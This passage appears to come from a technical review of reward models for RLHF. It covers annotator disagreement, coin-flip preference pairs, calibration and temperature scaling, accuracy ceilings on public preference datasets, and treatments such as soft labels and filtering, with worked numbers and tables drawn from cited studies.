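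Suppose two responses have equal means and ρ is zero. With s = 0.3 for both, the model predicts that 76 percent of annotators will call a tie and 12 percent will slightly prefer each response. With s = 2 for both, it predicts that only 14 percent will call a tie and 30 percent will significantly prefer each response. The second number, s, distinguishes these two cases, while an ordinary reward model would describe both by a gap of zero.

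To detect disputes, the researchers computed |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(s_A + s_B) from the two outputs, with λ tuned on 500 separate pairs, and treated low values as signs of disagreement. For HelpSteer2, they also trained a classifier to predict how many annotators will give a response each score from 1 to 5, and used it to flag responses likely to get both ones and fives.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
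|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| New mean-and-variance method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier of scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional models improved the AUROC by about 0.16 on each dataset. They lost no accuracy on MultiPref, but on HelpSteer2 the classifier lost about two percentage points. The earlier method ignores ties and the strength of preferences, which may be why it did worse on both measures. The gains show that the text of a pair contains some information about whether people will disagree. But a model with an AUROC of 0.648 still ranks a disputed pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order more than a third of the time, so these models would be unreliable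 filters.

*RewardUQ* studies a model's uncertainty about its own rewards, which is different from disagreement among annotators. Its methods give each reward an upper and a lower bound. Suppose two responses both have a reward of 0. If the bounds are ±0.1, the predicted preference probability lies between 0.45 and 0.55, so there is good evidence of an even split. If they are ±1, it lies between 0.12 and 0.88, and the true preference could be strong in either direction. More labels would narrow the second range, but they wouldn't reduce annotators' disagreement on a coin-flip pair.

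### Calibration on benchmarks with correct answers

Most published calibration results for reward models come from benchmarks where each prompt has a known correct answer. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested the Bradley-Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each prompt in that benchmark has one correct response and three wrong ones. The researchers used the extension of the Bradley-Terry model to more than two items to convert the four rewards into each response's probability of being the best, then computed the expected calibration error (ECE) over ten bins. Their printed formula divides each raw reward by the sum of all four, which doesn't work for negative rewards, so they presumably exponentiated the rewards first.

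Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. Calibration correlated most strongly, though not perfectly, with the overall leaderboard score. Among the categories, the correlation was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that correctness comes in degrees for safety and staying on topic, whereas one small slip can ruin a mathematical answer that otherwise looks good.

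A model can be perfectly calibrated without being able to pick the right response, for example by giving all four responses the same reward and so always predicting 25 percent. But where every prompt has a correct answer, large reward gaps are justified for a model that is nearly always right. The same gaps would be badly overconfident on pairs where neither response is better, so a low ECE on this benchmark is little evidence of good calibration on coin-flip pairs.

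The same limitation applies to *RewardUQ*, whose models had an ECE below 0.1 on the original RewardBench. The smaller models' predictions clustered around 0.5, and those far from 0.5 were slightly overconfident. *RewardUQ* also rejected training settings with an ECE above 0.05 on validation data, so its results reflect careful tuning rather than ordinary training.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has a category for equally good answers, called Ties. It contains 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and countless wrong ones. The calibration study left Ties out because its prompts have several correct answers. The Ties score depends on whether every correct answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one, and on whether the margin between correct and wrong answers exceeds the difference between the highest- and lowest-scored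 correct answers.

Suppose a model gives "red" a reward of 5, "green" 3 and the wrong answer "brown" 2. It ranks red and green above brown, as it should, but fails the second check because red and green are 2 apart and green is only 1 above brown. If brown's reward were 0, the model would pass, but it would still predict that 88 percent of people prefer the answer "red" to "green".

Multiplying every reward by ten wouldn't change the result of either check, so the category tests whether gaps between correct answers are small relative to the gaps between correct and wrong answers, not whether they are small enough to be calibrated. It also covers ties that are agreed on rather than pairs that annotators disagree about.

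Even this relative test separated models that otherwise looked similar. In the 2025 results, the model with the highest overall score, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, scored 81.2 on Ties, while a 4-billion-parameter model from the same series scored 67.4. Training data also had a large effect. Malik and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on different preference data and got 62.4 with one dataset, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with both. Combining the datasets helped an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model much less, raising its score from 57.5 with the better single dataset to 60.6.

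### A well-calibrated reward model from 2022

Noisy human labels don't have to make a reward model overconfident. In April 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic plotted accuracy against the gap between the two responses' scores for reward models of up to 52 billion parameters. They held out 35 percent of the data for this test, rather than the usual 5 percent, for better statistics. A model trained and tested only on helpfulness comparisons very closely followed σ(gap), the accuracy expected of a calibrated model. One trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident, although the usual complaint about reward models is overconfidence.

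Several features of the training would have limited inflation. The models typically saw each comparison once, the researchers had removed the weakest preferences, and the static helpfulness dataset had about 96,000 comparisons.

The result is several years old and applies to responses like those in the training data. On separately written comparisons, the models were confidently wrong in three cases where one response admitted ignorance and the other was polished but misleading. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work, and the model scored a detailed answer with subtle errors far above "I'm sorry but I don't know the answer."

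A model can also be well calibrated on average and still be wrong about coin-flip pairs. At a gap of 1.1, a calibrated model is right 75 percent of the time. The pairs at that gap could all have p = 0.75, or half could be coin flips and half could be pairs on which everyone would agree with the model. With one label per pair, both cases produce the same calibration diagram.

### Why one temperature isn't enough

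Developers sometimes need probabilities from a reward model, for example to decide which outputs are safe to release. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends a separate calibration step for this. The most common method is temperature scaling, which divides every gap by the same number T and so predicts σ(gap / T). Developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on pairs the model hasn't trained on. A T above 1 makes all predictions less confident.

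The method has only one parameter to fit and so needs little data, which is why *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) uses it to correct methods that combine several workers' labels. It also leaves the ranking of responses, and therefore accuracy, unchanged. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with average gaps 7 to 22 percent smaller than those of reference models, but with accuracy within one percentage point of theirs.

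Temperature scaling gives the same probability to every pair with the same gap. Suppose the gap is 2 on every test pair. Half the pairs are clear, so every annotator chooses the correct answer, and the model ranks that answer higher. The other half are coin flips. The model predicts 88 percent on every pair but is right 75 percent of the time. Solving σ(2/T) = 0.75 gives T = 2 / log 3 ≈ 1.82, which lowers the prediction to 75 percent on clear pairs and coin flips alike.

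| | Clear pairs | Coin-flip pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed accuracy | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Prediction before scaling | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Prediction with T = 1.82 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Loss before scaling | 0.13 | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| Loss with T = 1.82 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Lowest possible loss | 0 | 0.69 | 0.35 |

The ECE falls from 0.13 to zero, but calibration on the clear pairs gets worse. Predictions are now 25 points too low on those pairs and 25 points too high on coin flips. Scaling achieves less than a quarter of the possible reduction in loss, because the rest would require knowing which pairs are coin flips.

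The best temperature also depends on the share of pairs that are coin flips. If 80 percent of the pairs were coin flips, the model would be right 60 percent of the time and the best T would be 4.9. A temperature fitted on one kind of prompt can therefore be far off on another, even if the reward model behaves the same way on both.

Researchers have found large differences of this kind in experiments on other classifiers. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, fitted one temperature to ordinary single labels and another to the full distribution of human answers. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human judgments per example, the second temperature was about 2.2 to 3.5 times as high as the first. On photographs, where people mostly agreed, it was only about 1.3 times as high.

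Majority labels probably explain part of the difference, since they remove disagreement from the calibration data, just as they do from the training data. Labels from randomly chosen individual annotators would avoid this problem because their average loss equals the loss against the actual share of annotators who preferred each response. With enough pairs, fitting to either gives the same temperature. The language examples were also unusually ambiguous, which would call for a higher temperature in any case.

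Dogah found the same pattern with isotonic regression, which can replace the curve σ(gap / T) with any rising curve. Applied to a reward model, it would still map equal gaps to equal probabilities. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) proposes a reward model with a separate temperature for each group of values that annotators may apply, so the same gap can give different probabilities. In the example above, two temperatures would be enough, a very low one for the clear pairs and a very high one for the coin flips, provided the two groups could be told apart by something other than the gap.

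### What a policy learns from these rewards

In reinforcement learning, the language model that developers train on the rewards is the policy. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the policy that scores best writes each response with a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^(reward / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Take two equally good responses that the original model writes equally often. With equal rewards, they stay equally likely. With a gap of 2 and β = 1, the policy writes the higher-scored one 88 percent of the time, and with β = 0.5, 98 percent of the time. The policy loses variety without any gain in quality. When opinion is divided, as with the long and short answers about necklaces, it learns to serve one group of users at the expense of the other.

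Dividing all rewards by T has the same effect here as multiplying β by T, so a global temperature that weakens the push towards arbitrary favourites also weakens the push towards better answers. Malik and colleagues had this balance in mind when they designed the second check in Ties, which tests whether the reward for becoming correct exceeds the reward for settling on one correct answer. Rescaling has no effect on best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the rewards.

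Coin-flip pairs may also matter more as the policy improves. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models ranked pairs less accurately when both responses scored above a threshold, and that accuracy fell further as they raised the threshold. The possible reasons they give are that good responses are harder to tell apart, that the training data contained few of them, and that their scores lie close together.

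## Why is held-out accuracy on public preference datasets often only 60 to 70 percent?

Reward models often match only 60 to 70 percent of the held-out labels in a public preference dataset, partly because some labels are effectively random and no model can predict those better than chance. Random labels rarely explain the whole shortfall, though, because models also miss preferences that most annotators share. A single accuracy figure can't separate the two causes. Researchers also need several judgments of the same pair, which most public datasets lack.

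### The accuracy ceiling and the agreement rate

Suppose a model knows the preference probability p of every pair in a test set. Its best strategy is to give the higher reward to whichever response most annotators prefer. One randomly chosen annotator's label then matches the model's ranking with probability max(p, 1 − p), so

accuracy ceiling = mean of max(p, 1 − p).

A model can beat this only by luck or by knowing something about the individual annotator.

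Two annotators who judge a pair independently both choose A with probability p² and both choose B with probability (1 − p)², so

agreement rate = mean of p² + (1 − p)².

People often treat the agreement rate as the ceiling, but it is usually lower. To see why, write e = |2p − 1|, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a unanimous pair. The two formulas become

accuracy ceiling = (1 + mean of e) / 2 and agreement rate = (1 + mean of e²) / 2.

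An agreement rate of 63 percent means that the average of e² is 0.26. The average of e could then be anything from 0.26 to √0.26 ≈ 0.51, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs.

| Pairs in the test set | Agreement rate | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 74% coin flips, 26% unanimous | 63% | 63% |
| Half coin flips, half with p = 0.86 | 63% | 68% |
| p = 0.755 on every pair | 63% | 75.5% |

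The ceiling on held-out accuracy is at least the rate at which two annotators agree, because one annotator's label can be predicted by copying another's. Predicting the majority label is more accurate whenever annotators lean one way without being unanimous.

### How random test labels hide skill

If a share c of the test pairs are coin flips and the model matches a share a of the labels on the rest, its measured accuracy is

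c/2 + (1 − c)·a.

If 40 percent of the pairs are coin flips, a measured accuracy of 65 percent means 75 percent accuracy on the clear pairs. If 60 percent are coin flips, it means 87.5 percent. At 70 percent coin flips, the model would have to be right on every clear pair to reach 65 percent overall.

Coin flips also bring the scores of good and mediocre models closer together. If 60 percent of the pairs are coin flips, a model that is right on 80 percent of the clear pairs scores 62 percent overall, and one that is right on 90 percent scores 66 percent. With 1,000 test pairs, each of those scores has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

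Small differences in accuracy on a noisy test can still be informative. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that includes 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena. The researchers used nine reward models, which scored between 56.6 and 66.6 percent on those votes, to train nine copies of a Llama model. Chatbot Arena visitors then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models. Of all the measures tried, accuracy on the human votes best predicted how highly visitors rated these models. The correlation reached 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model by its weaker categories of prompt. Nine is a small sample, but accuracy should not have predicted anything if random labels had made it meaningless.

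### Published agreement rates and accuracies

Much of the evidence on older datasets comes from RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. They tested more than 80 models on their own curated pairs and on human-labelled test sets from earlier projects. The table combines their best results with figures from the papers that introduced the other datasets and from the 2026 memorisation study.

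| Dataset | Agreement rate between people | Reward-model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries (2020) | 73%, between researchers | 76.7%, best model in 2024 |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF (2022) | 63%, between researchers and crowd workers | 75.7% on helpfulness pairs, best model in 2024 |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 72.6%, between labelers | 72.4% |
| Llama 2, helpfulness (2023) | – | 63.2% |
| Llama 2, safety (2023) | – | 64.5% |
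| Chatbot Arena votes (2024) | – | 66.6%, best reward model |
| PRISM (2026 result) | – | 65% |
| Community Alignment (2026 result) | – | 72% |

Lambert and colleagues write that disagreement between annotators limits accuracy on the Anthropic and OpenAI test sets to between 60 and 70 percent, but their own results are higher. Any accuracy that a model achieves on labels it hasn't seen is a lower bound on the ceiling, as an agreement rate is. If the 75.7 percent on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs is sound, the ceiling there is at least about 75 percent, after allowing for sampling error on 6,192 pairs. At most about half of the pairs can then be exact coin flips.

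That accuracy also rules out reading Anthropic's 63 percent agreement rate as the agreement between two crowd workers with the same range of tastes. If it were, the ceiling could be no higher than 75.5 percent, a reward model with 3 billion parameters would have reached it, and every pair would need almost exactly the same p. More likely, the researchers and the crowd workers had different standards. Crowd workers could agree perfectly among themselves and still match the researchers only 63 percent of the time, in which case the ceiling for predicting the crowd workers' labels would be 100 percent.

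The model may have had other advantages. Its name indicates that its developers trained it on HH-RLHF, so it could have learned these crowd workers' habits. The workers also wrote the user's side of each conversation, which might reveal something about their tastes. Any overlap between the training and test conversations would also inflate the score.

InstructGPT's numbers are easier to compare, because the agreement rate is between labelers hired for the same project. The reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have, but it could still be below the ceiling, since an agreement rate of 72.6 percent allows a ceiling of up to 83.6 percent. For the summaries, the best model's 76.7 percent is above the agreement rate of 73 percent, but that rate has a margin of 4 points, so the comparison rules out very little.

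The Chatbot Arena accuracies exclude tie votes. A panel of language models that Frick and colleagues used as judges matched 68.6 percent of the remaining votes, two points more than the best reward model. On mathematics prompts, the panel matched 73.6 percent and the reward model 68.6 percent, so at least five points of the reward model's error on those prompts weren't due to random votes.

### Low accuracy when the labels are reliable

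Reward models' accuracy can fall in the same range even when the labels contain almost no randomness. Frick and colleagues also built pairs from questions with checkable answers, such as programming tasks that come with tests. For each question, they sampled 32 responses from one language model and paired correct ones with incorrect ones. Athene-RM-70B, the reward model that did best on the Chatbot Arena votes, scored the correct response higher 69 percent of the time on average. Its accuracy was 79 percent on competition mathematics and 59 percent on graduate-level science questions.

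The ceiling on these pairs should be close to 100 percent, so the model's own errors account for nearly all of the 31-point shortfall. Model errors may be more or less common on human votes about ordinary conversations, which are a different task. But an accuracy of 65 or 70 percent is not by itself evidence that many of a dataset's labels are coin flips.

### Length and other shortcuts

A rule that always picks the longer response matched 59.8 percent of the Chatbot Arena votes, while Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a reward model with 340 billion parameters, matched 59.3 percent. A model that learned little more than "longer is better" could therefore come close to the usual 60 to 70 percent.

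Reward models do much worse when the shorter response won. Athene-RM-70B was right on 55.8 percent of those pairs, compared with roughly 74 percent when the longer response won, a figure inferred from its overall score. Starling-RM-7B-alpha was right on only 38.6 percent of the pairs where the shorter response won.

Some of that drop would occur even if overall accuracy stayed the same. On coin-flip pairs, a model that always picks the longer response does no worse than any other, but all its mistakes are on pairs where the shorter response happened to win. A length shortcut lowers overall accuracy only when it picks the longer response in pairs where most people would prefer the shorter one.

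Avoiding the shortcut isn't enough either. Nemotron had the highest accuracy of any model on pairs where the shorter response won, at 62.7 percent, but its overall accuracy was among the lowest.

### New annotators, new data and small models

A reward model may learn the tastes of the people who labeled its training data. OpenAI tested this for InstructGPT by dividing its labelers into five groups and training on four groups at a time. Accuracy was 72.4 percent for labelers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6 percent for the others. This loss of about 3 points is too small to explain most of the gap to the ceiling, but OpenAI had selected and instructed all of these labelers, so differences between unrelated groups could be larger.

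Accuracy can fall much further when a reward model is tested on another kind of data. The model that scored 75.7 percent on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs scored 58.1 percent on OpenAI's summaries. The best model on the summaries, at 76.7 percent, scored only 33.8 percent on a test set built from Reddit votes. Random test labels can't explain a score that low, because they pull accuracy towards 50 percent, so the model must have learned something that the new annotators consistently disagreed with.

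Public leaderboards often combine the two problems, since they test a model on data from projects its developers had no part in. A score of 60 percent may then reflect the mismatch more than the quality of the labels.

Model size has a less consistent effect. The 8-billion-parameter version of Athene matched 64.6 percent of the Chatbot Arena votes, two points less than the 70-billion version. But Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model did worse than its 8-billion one, with 56.6 percent compared to 62.4. The two Skywork models also start from different base models.

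### Wrong labels

Wrong labels on clear pairs lower a good model's accuracy twice as much as the same number of coin-flip labels. If 10 percent of the test pairs have the wrong label, a model that ranks every pair correctly scores 90 percent. If 10 percent are coin flips instead, it scores 95 percent on average, because half of the random labels match its ranking.

How much annotator mistakes lower the accuracy ceiling depends on whether annotators make the same ones. If annotators would otherwise agree but one in ten clicks the wrong button, the ceiling falls to 90 percent. If nearly every annotator prefers a fluent answer with a hidden error, the label is wrong but predictable, so the ceiling stays high. A reward model then scores better by learning the annotators' mistake than by penalizing the error.

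Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, tried to remove bad labels from HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair four times and kept the pair if at least three answers agreed. They removed pairs on which GPT-4 split evenly, pairs with identical or empty responses, and pairs whose chosen response was toxic.

In the main test set, GPT-4 agreed with 3,475 of the original labels, reversed 1,376 (28 percent of the pairs it decided) and split evenly on 175. Liu and colleagues treat the pairs they kept as correctly labelled, so they presumably used GPT-4's label where it reversed the original. If GPT-4 is always right about clear pairs, the 28 percent could come from a dataset with 28 percent wrong labels and no coin flips, or from one with no wrong labels and 57 percent coin flips, because GPT-4 would reverse about half of the coin flips.

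AI judges often give consistent answers on pairs that divide people, so the share of coin-flip pairs could be higher than the 3 percent (175 pairs) that split evenly.

The reversal rate also varied between parts of the dataset. GPT-4 reversed 24 percent of its decided labels in the basic helpfulness test set but 45 percent in the "online" one, which Anthropic collected with later and stronger models. A 45 percent reversal rate is barely better than chance agreement. The higher rate fits Anthropic's finding that its reward models ranked pairs less accurately when both responses were good.

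On the cleaned main test set, the ten reward models scored between 46.3 and 80.2 percent, with Starling-34B scoring highest. Its accuracy on the three cleaned helpfulness sets averages 79 percent, weighted by size. Lambert and colleagues measured 66.4 percent for the same model on what appear to be largely the same pairs with the original labels, so relabelling the test set seems to have raised its score by about 12 points.

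At least part of the increase comes from Starling's training rather than the removal of noise. Its developers trained it on rankings by GPT-4, so it would match GPT-4's labels better than people's even if both sets were equally good. The prompt also always showed GPT-4 the originally chosen response first. If GPT-4 tends to favor the first response it reads, it reversed too few labels.

Not every model scored high even with cleaner labels. Reward models built on Pythia, a family of small language models, scored 59.4 percent with 1.4 billion parameters, 62.4 percent with 2.8 billion and 72.2 percent with 6.9 billion. They may also have been trained differently, but the two smaller ones evidently had problems that relabelling the test set couldn't fix.

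### Random labels in the training data

Random labels do less damage in the training data than in the test set. Suppose that coin flips replace a share c of the training labels, regardless of what the pairs contain. The expected share of labels for A changes from p to

(1 − c)·p + c/2.

Replacing some labels with coin flips moves p closer to one half but keeps it on the same side. For example, replacing half the labels changes p from 0.75 to 0.625. As with the swapped labels described earlier, the reward gap shrinks but the ranking stays the same.

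The model needs more training data. At p = 0.75, it takes about 12 labels before the expected majority is two standard errors from an even split. At p = 0.625, it takes 60. But coin-flip labels in the test set lower measured accuracy no matter how large the test set is.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) replaced human annotators with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and treated its rewards as the truth. They trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled using those rewards. In the clean version, the label always went to the response with the higher true reward. In the noisy version, they drew each label once from the Bradley-Terry probability and kept it fixed.

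The noisy labels differed from the clean ones on 33.6 percent of pairs, so a model that ranked every pair perfectly would score only 66.4 percent when tested on the noisy labels. That is within the 60 to 70 percent range common on public preference datasets.

The noisy labels were still useful for training. The researchers had the small reward models pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each amount of training data, they recorded the highest average gain in true reward over a random response. As the number of comparisons M grew from 600 to 300,000, this gain rose roughly in line with √(log M), with or without label noise.

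The trend was a little less regular with noisy labels. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the formula explained 95.1 percent of the variation in the gain, compared with 99.2 percent for clean labels. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, it explained 96.3 percent with noisy labels and 98.9 percent with clean ones. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy data needs more comparisons before the errors average out. These percentages measure how closely the results follow the formula, not how much the noise reduced the reward.

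The shape of the curve suggests that the effect is modest in large datasets. The fivefold loss calculated above would be like going from 300,000 labels to 60,000, which would undo a little under a quarter of the gain from increasing the dataset from 600 labels to 300,000. This estimate is rough because it combines a calculation for a single pair with a curve for whole datasets.

The small models made only one pass over the data. With one label per pair and thousands of parameters per comparison, they might have memorised the noise and performed worse if they had made several passes.

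The noise was also of a kind that does little harm. Labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry probability are most random where the true rewards are close, so picking the wrong response there matters little. They are also symmetric, meaning a tie is equally likely to go either way. If annotators instead pick the longer response whenever they can't decide, the errors all favor longer responses, and more data only teaches the model to prefer length. Even symmetric noise can change a ranking when it is much heavier on some comparisons than others, as in the earlier example where uneven attention put the second-best response first.

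### Telling the causes apart

Labeling each pair more than once gives the most direct estimate of the ceiling on accuracy. Two labels per pair give an agreement rate, which is compatible with a wide range of ceilings. Four labels per pair narrow that range. The table shows the two extreme cases again, with an agreement rate of 63 percent.

| Result of four labels on one pair | 74% coin flips, 26% unanimous | p = 0.755 on every pair |
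|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 35% | 33% |
| Three against one | 37% | 47% |
| Two against two | 28% | 21% |

The share of unanimous pairs is nearly the same in both cases, so it is almost no help in telling them apart. The share of three-to-one splits differs by ten points, which is detectable with a few hundred pairs. With ten labels per pair, the unanimous share also helps distinguish the cases, at 26 percent in the first column and 6 percent in the second.

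When each pair has only one label, accuracy can be broken down by how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response. Meta did this in its Llama 2 paper (2023) for two separate reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
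|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7 | 64.6 | 94.3 |
| Better | 67.5 | 57.5 | 76.3 |
| Slightly better | 60.9 | 53.8 | 65.7 |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7 | 52.2 | 55.3 |
| All pairs | 63.2 | 56.2 | 64.5 |

Accuracy on the weakest preferences was close to chance for both models, as it would be if most of those pairs were coin flips. The overall figures of 63 and 64 percent therefore average over very different results. On safety, the model was almost always right when the annotator saw a significant difference.

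Comparing the two models on the helpfulness pairs separates the effect of the labels from the effect of the model. Both were scored against the same labels, so random labels can't explain why the helpfulness model did better. Its lead is 16 points on the clearest pairs and under 3 on the weakest. A poorly matched model loses the most accuracy on clear pairs, where there is something to learn, while random labels reduce accuracy most on pairs where the annotator was unsure.

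The helpfulness model still misranked 19 percent of the pairs with a significant difference. It may have failed to capture qualities that most people would notice, or, as with the PRISM ratings, other annotators might have disagreed just as firmly. Distinguishing these explanations requires repeated labels for the same pairs.

A breakdown by strength also helps avoid misleading comparisons between datasets. For the Reddit-based test set, Lambert and colleagues kept only pairs with a larger difference in votes, which makes them easier. The best model scored 80.9 percent on that set and 60.5 percent on OpenAI's summaries, and part of this difference comes from the choice of pairs.

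Comparing training and held-out accuracy helps find problems with generalisation. The fairest training figure is the accuracy on each new batch before the model learns from it. Random labels lower this figure and the accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source equally. If a model gets 75 percent on new training batches but 60 percent on a public test set, the test set probably has different annotators, a different kind of response or noisier labels. If it gets 65 percent on both, it may have reached the ceiling, or it may be too weak or have too little data. Training a larger model or adding data can show which, because accuracy can't keep rising once it has reached the ceiling.

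Accuracy on pairs the model has already trained on is harder to interpret. If it rises far above held-out accuracy over several passes, the model has memorised many labels, but the PRISM results suggest those labels aren't necessarily coin flips.

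## What should be done with coin-flip pairs in training?

For a pair known to be a coin flip, the most direct treatment is a training target of 0.5, which pulls the two rewards together whichever response the annotator chose. But coin-flip pairs are hard to identify, because most datasets have one label per pair, and every method for finding them also picks up pairs that are hard to judge but do have a better response.

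### Finding the pairs

Asking more annotators is the most reliable way to identify coin-flip pairs, but a handful isn't enough. Three annotators will all agree on a quarter of coin-flip pairs, and they will split on 27 percent of the pairs where 90 percent of people prefer the same response. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate that when p is between 0.3 and 0.7, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 annotators, depending on the confidence required. They consider that workload unacceptable.

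How developers combine the labels also matters. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five annotators rate each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for zero. They averaged the three most similar ratings for each pair and rounded the result. They then dropped the 22 percent of pairs that rounded to zero and another 10 percent whose three ratings were more than two points apart. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.878.

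Some of that rise comes from the procedure itself, which discards dissenting ratings before measuring agreement. The procedure can also keep coin-flip pairs, and it keeps more of them as the number of annotators grows. Suppose every annotator has only a slight preference, equally likely to go either way. With three annotators, the procedure keeps 25 percent of such pairs. With four it keeps 62.5 percent, and with five it keeps all of them, since at least three of any five ratings must agree.

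A tie option or a strength rating is much cheaper. But "about the same" can mean that the responses are equally good or that the annotator didn't look long enough to find the difference, as could easily happen with the two Go programs. The HelpSteer2-Preference annotators had no tie option because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences. Strength ratings also miss the pairs that divide people by taste, because each annotator is sure of their choice. Scoring the two responses separately is a poor substitute for comparing them directly. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases.

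Developers can also look for pairs whose two responses get almost equal scores from a trained reward model. Lin and colleagues tested this on 512 training pairs from HH-RLHF by having GPT-4 judge each pair 12 times. In the fifth of the pairs with the smallest score gaps, GPT-4's judgments split between 6–6 and 9–3 on nearly 40 percent of pairs, and it agreed with the recorded label less than half the time. In the fifth with the largest gaps, GPT-4 was unanimous on more than half the pairs and agreed with 83 percent of the labels. Small gaps therefore indicate ambiguity, but GPT-4 still clearly favored one response in many of the pairs with small gaps.

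A small gap may only mean that the model can't detect the difference. Averaging over an ensemble, as Wang and colleagues did with ten models, reduces the noise but doesn't help with differences that all the models miss. Disagreement among the models is probably a worse test for finding coin-flip pairs. In that ensemble, the spread was smallest on pairs with middling margins, so a filter based on disagreement would mostly flag strong preferences and wrong labels, and would miss the two clarifying questions about running. Whatever the test, it is safer to score each pair with models that didn't train on it, because a memorised coin flip looks like a clear preference.

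Developers can give annotators better tools for telling hidden differences from real ties. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) first had a language model describe each pair, including how objective and how controversial the choice was. Annotators then used search engines, code execution and other AI models to check the responses, but made the final judgment themselves. The table shows how a reward model's average benchmark score changed when annotators curated its additional training data in different ways.

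| How annotators judged the additional pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| No additional pairs | 71.0 |
| Conversation and responses only | 71.4 |
| With the descriptions | 72.1 |
| With the descriptions, outside tools and full protocol | 74.2 |

Most of the gain came from the tools and the protocol, as expected if many pairs are hard to judge because an important difference is hard to see. However, the experiment didn't measure how many close calls became clear ones.

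### What one training step does under each treatment

Suppose a reward model has learned to score longer answers higher, and it gives the longer answer in a coin-flip pair a 0.8 probability of being preferred. That probability corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39, but the correct gap is zero. The table shows how much one training step changes the gap, in units of the step size. Positive numbers mean the gap widens.

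| Treatment | Annotator chose the long answer | Annotator chose the short answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | +0.20 | −0.80 | −0.30 |
| Remove the pair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the pair only if the model agrees with the label | +0.20 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Flip the label if the model disagrees with it | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Soft label of 0.5 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Label smoothing of 0.1 | +0.10 | −0.70 | −0.30 |
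| Weight of one third | +0.07 | −0.27 | −0.10 |
| Required margin of 1 | +0.40 | −0.92 | −0.26 |
| Label moved 70 percent of the way to the model's prediction | +0.06 | −0.24 | −0.09 |

If every step used a fresh label, the ordinary loss would, on average, close the gap as fast as the soft label does. But when training reuses a single recorded label, only one of the two columns applies, so the two don't average out. The soft label is the only treatment here that closes the gap in both columns.

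### Removing pairs or giving them less weight

Removal leaves the gap wherever the other pairs put it. In the example, the model goes on preferring the long answer.

Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, ranked the pairs by the size of their gaps and trained new reward models on the top 40 to 90 percent. They then used each reward model to train a language model by reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared the language models' responses to 512 test prompts with those that annotators had chosen in the original dataset. The table gives each method's best win rate, in percent, and the share of the data that produced it.

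| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Pairs with the largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8 | 61.5 (70% of pairs) | 69.9 (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1 | 80.5 (40%) | 89.8 (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3 | 68.8 (60%) | 75.0 (50%) |

The filter beat both alternatives on all three models. The size of the gain is uncertain because the researchers picked the best share after seeing the results. Mistral also gained 4.5 points from a random subset, which gives some idea of how much these win rates vary by chance.

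The filtered reward models were about as accurate on held-out pairs as the others, but they had higher calibrated accuracy, which is Lin and colleagues' term for the accuracy predicted by a model's own reward differences. If a model's predicted accuracy rises and its actual accuracy doesn't, the model has become more confident, which is an improvement only if it was underconfident before.

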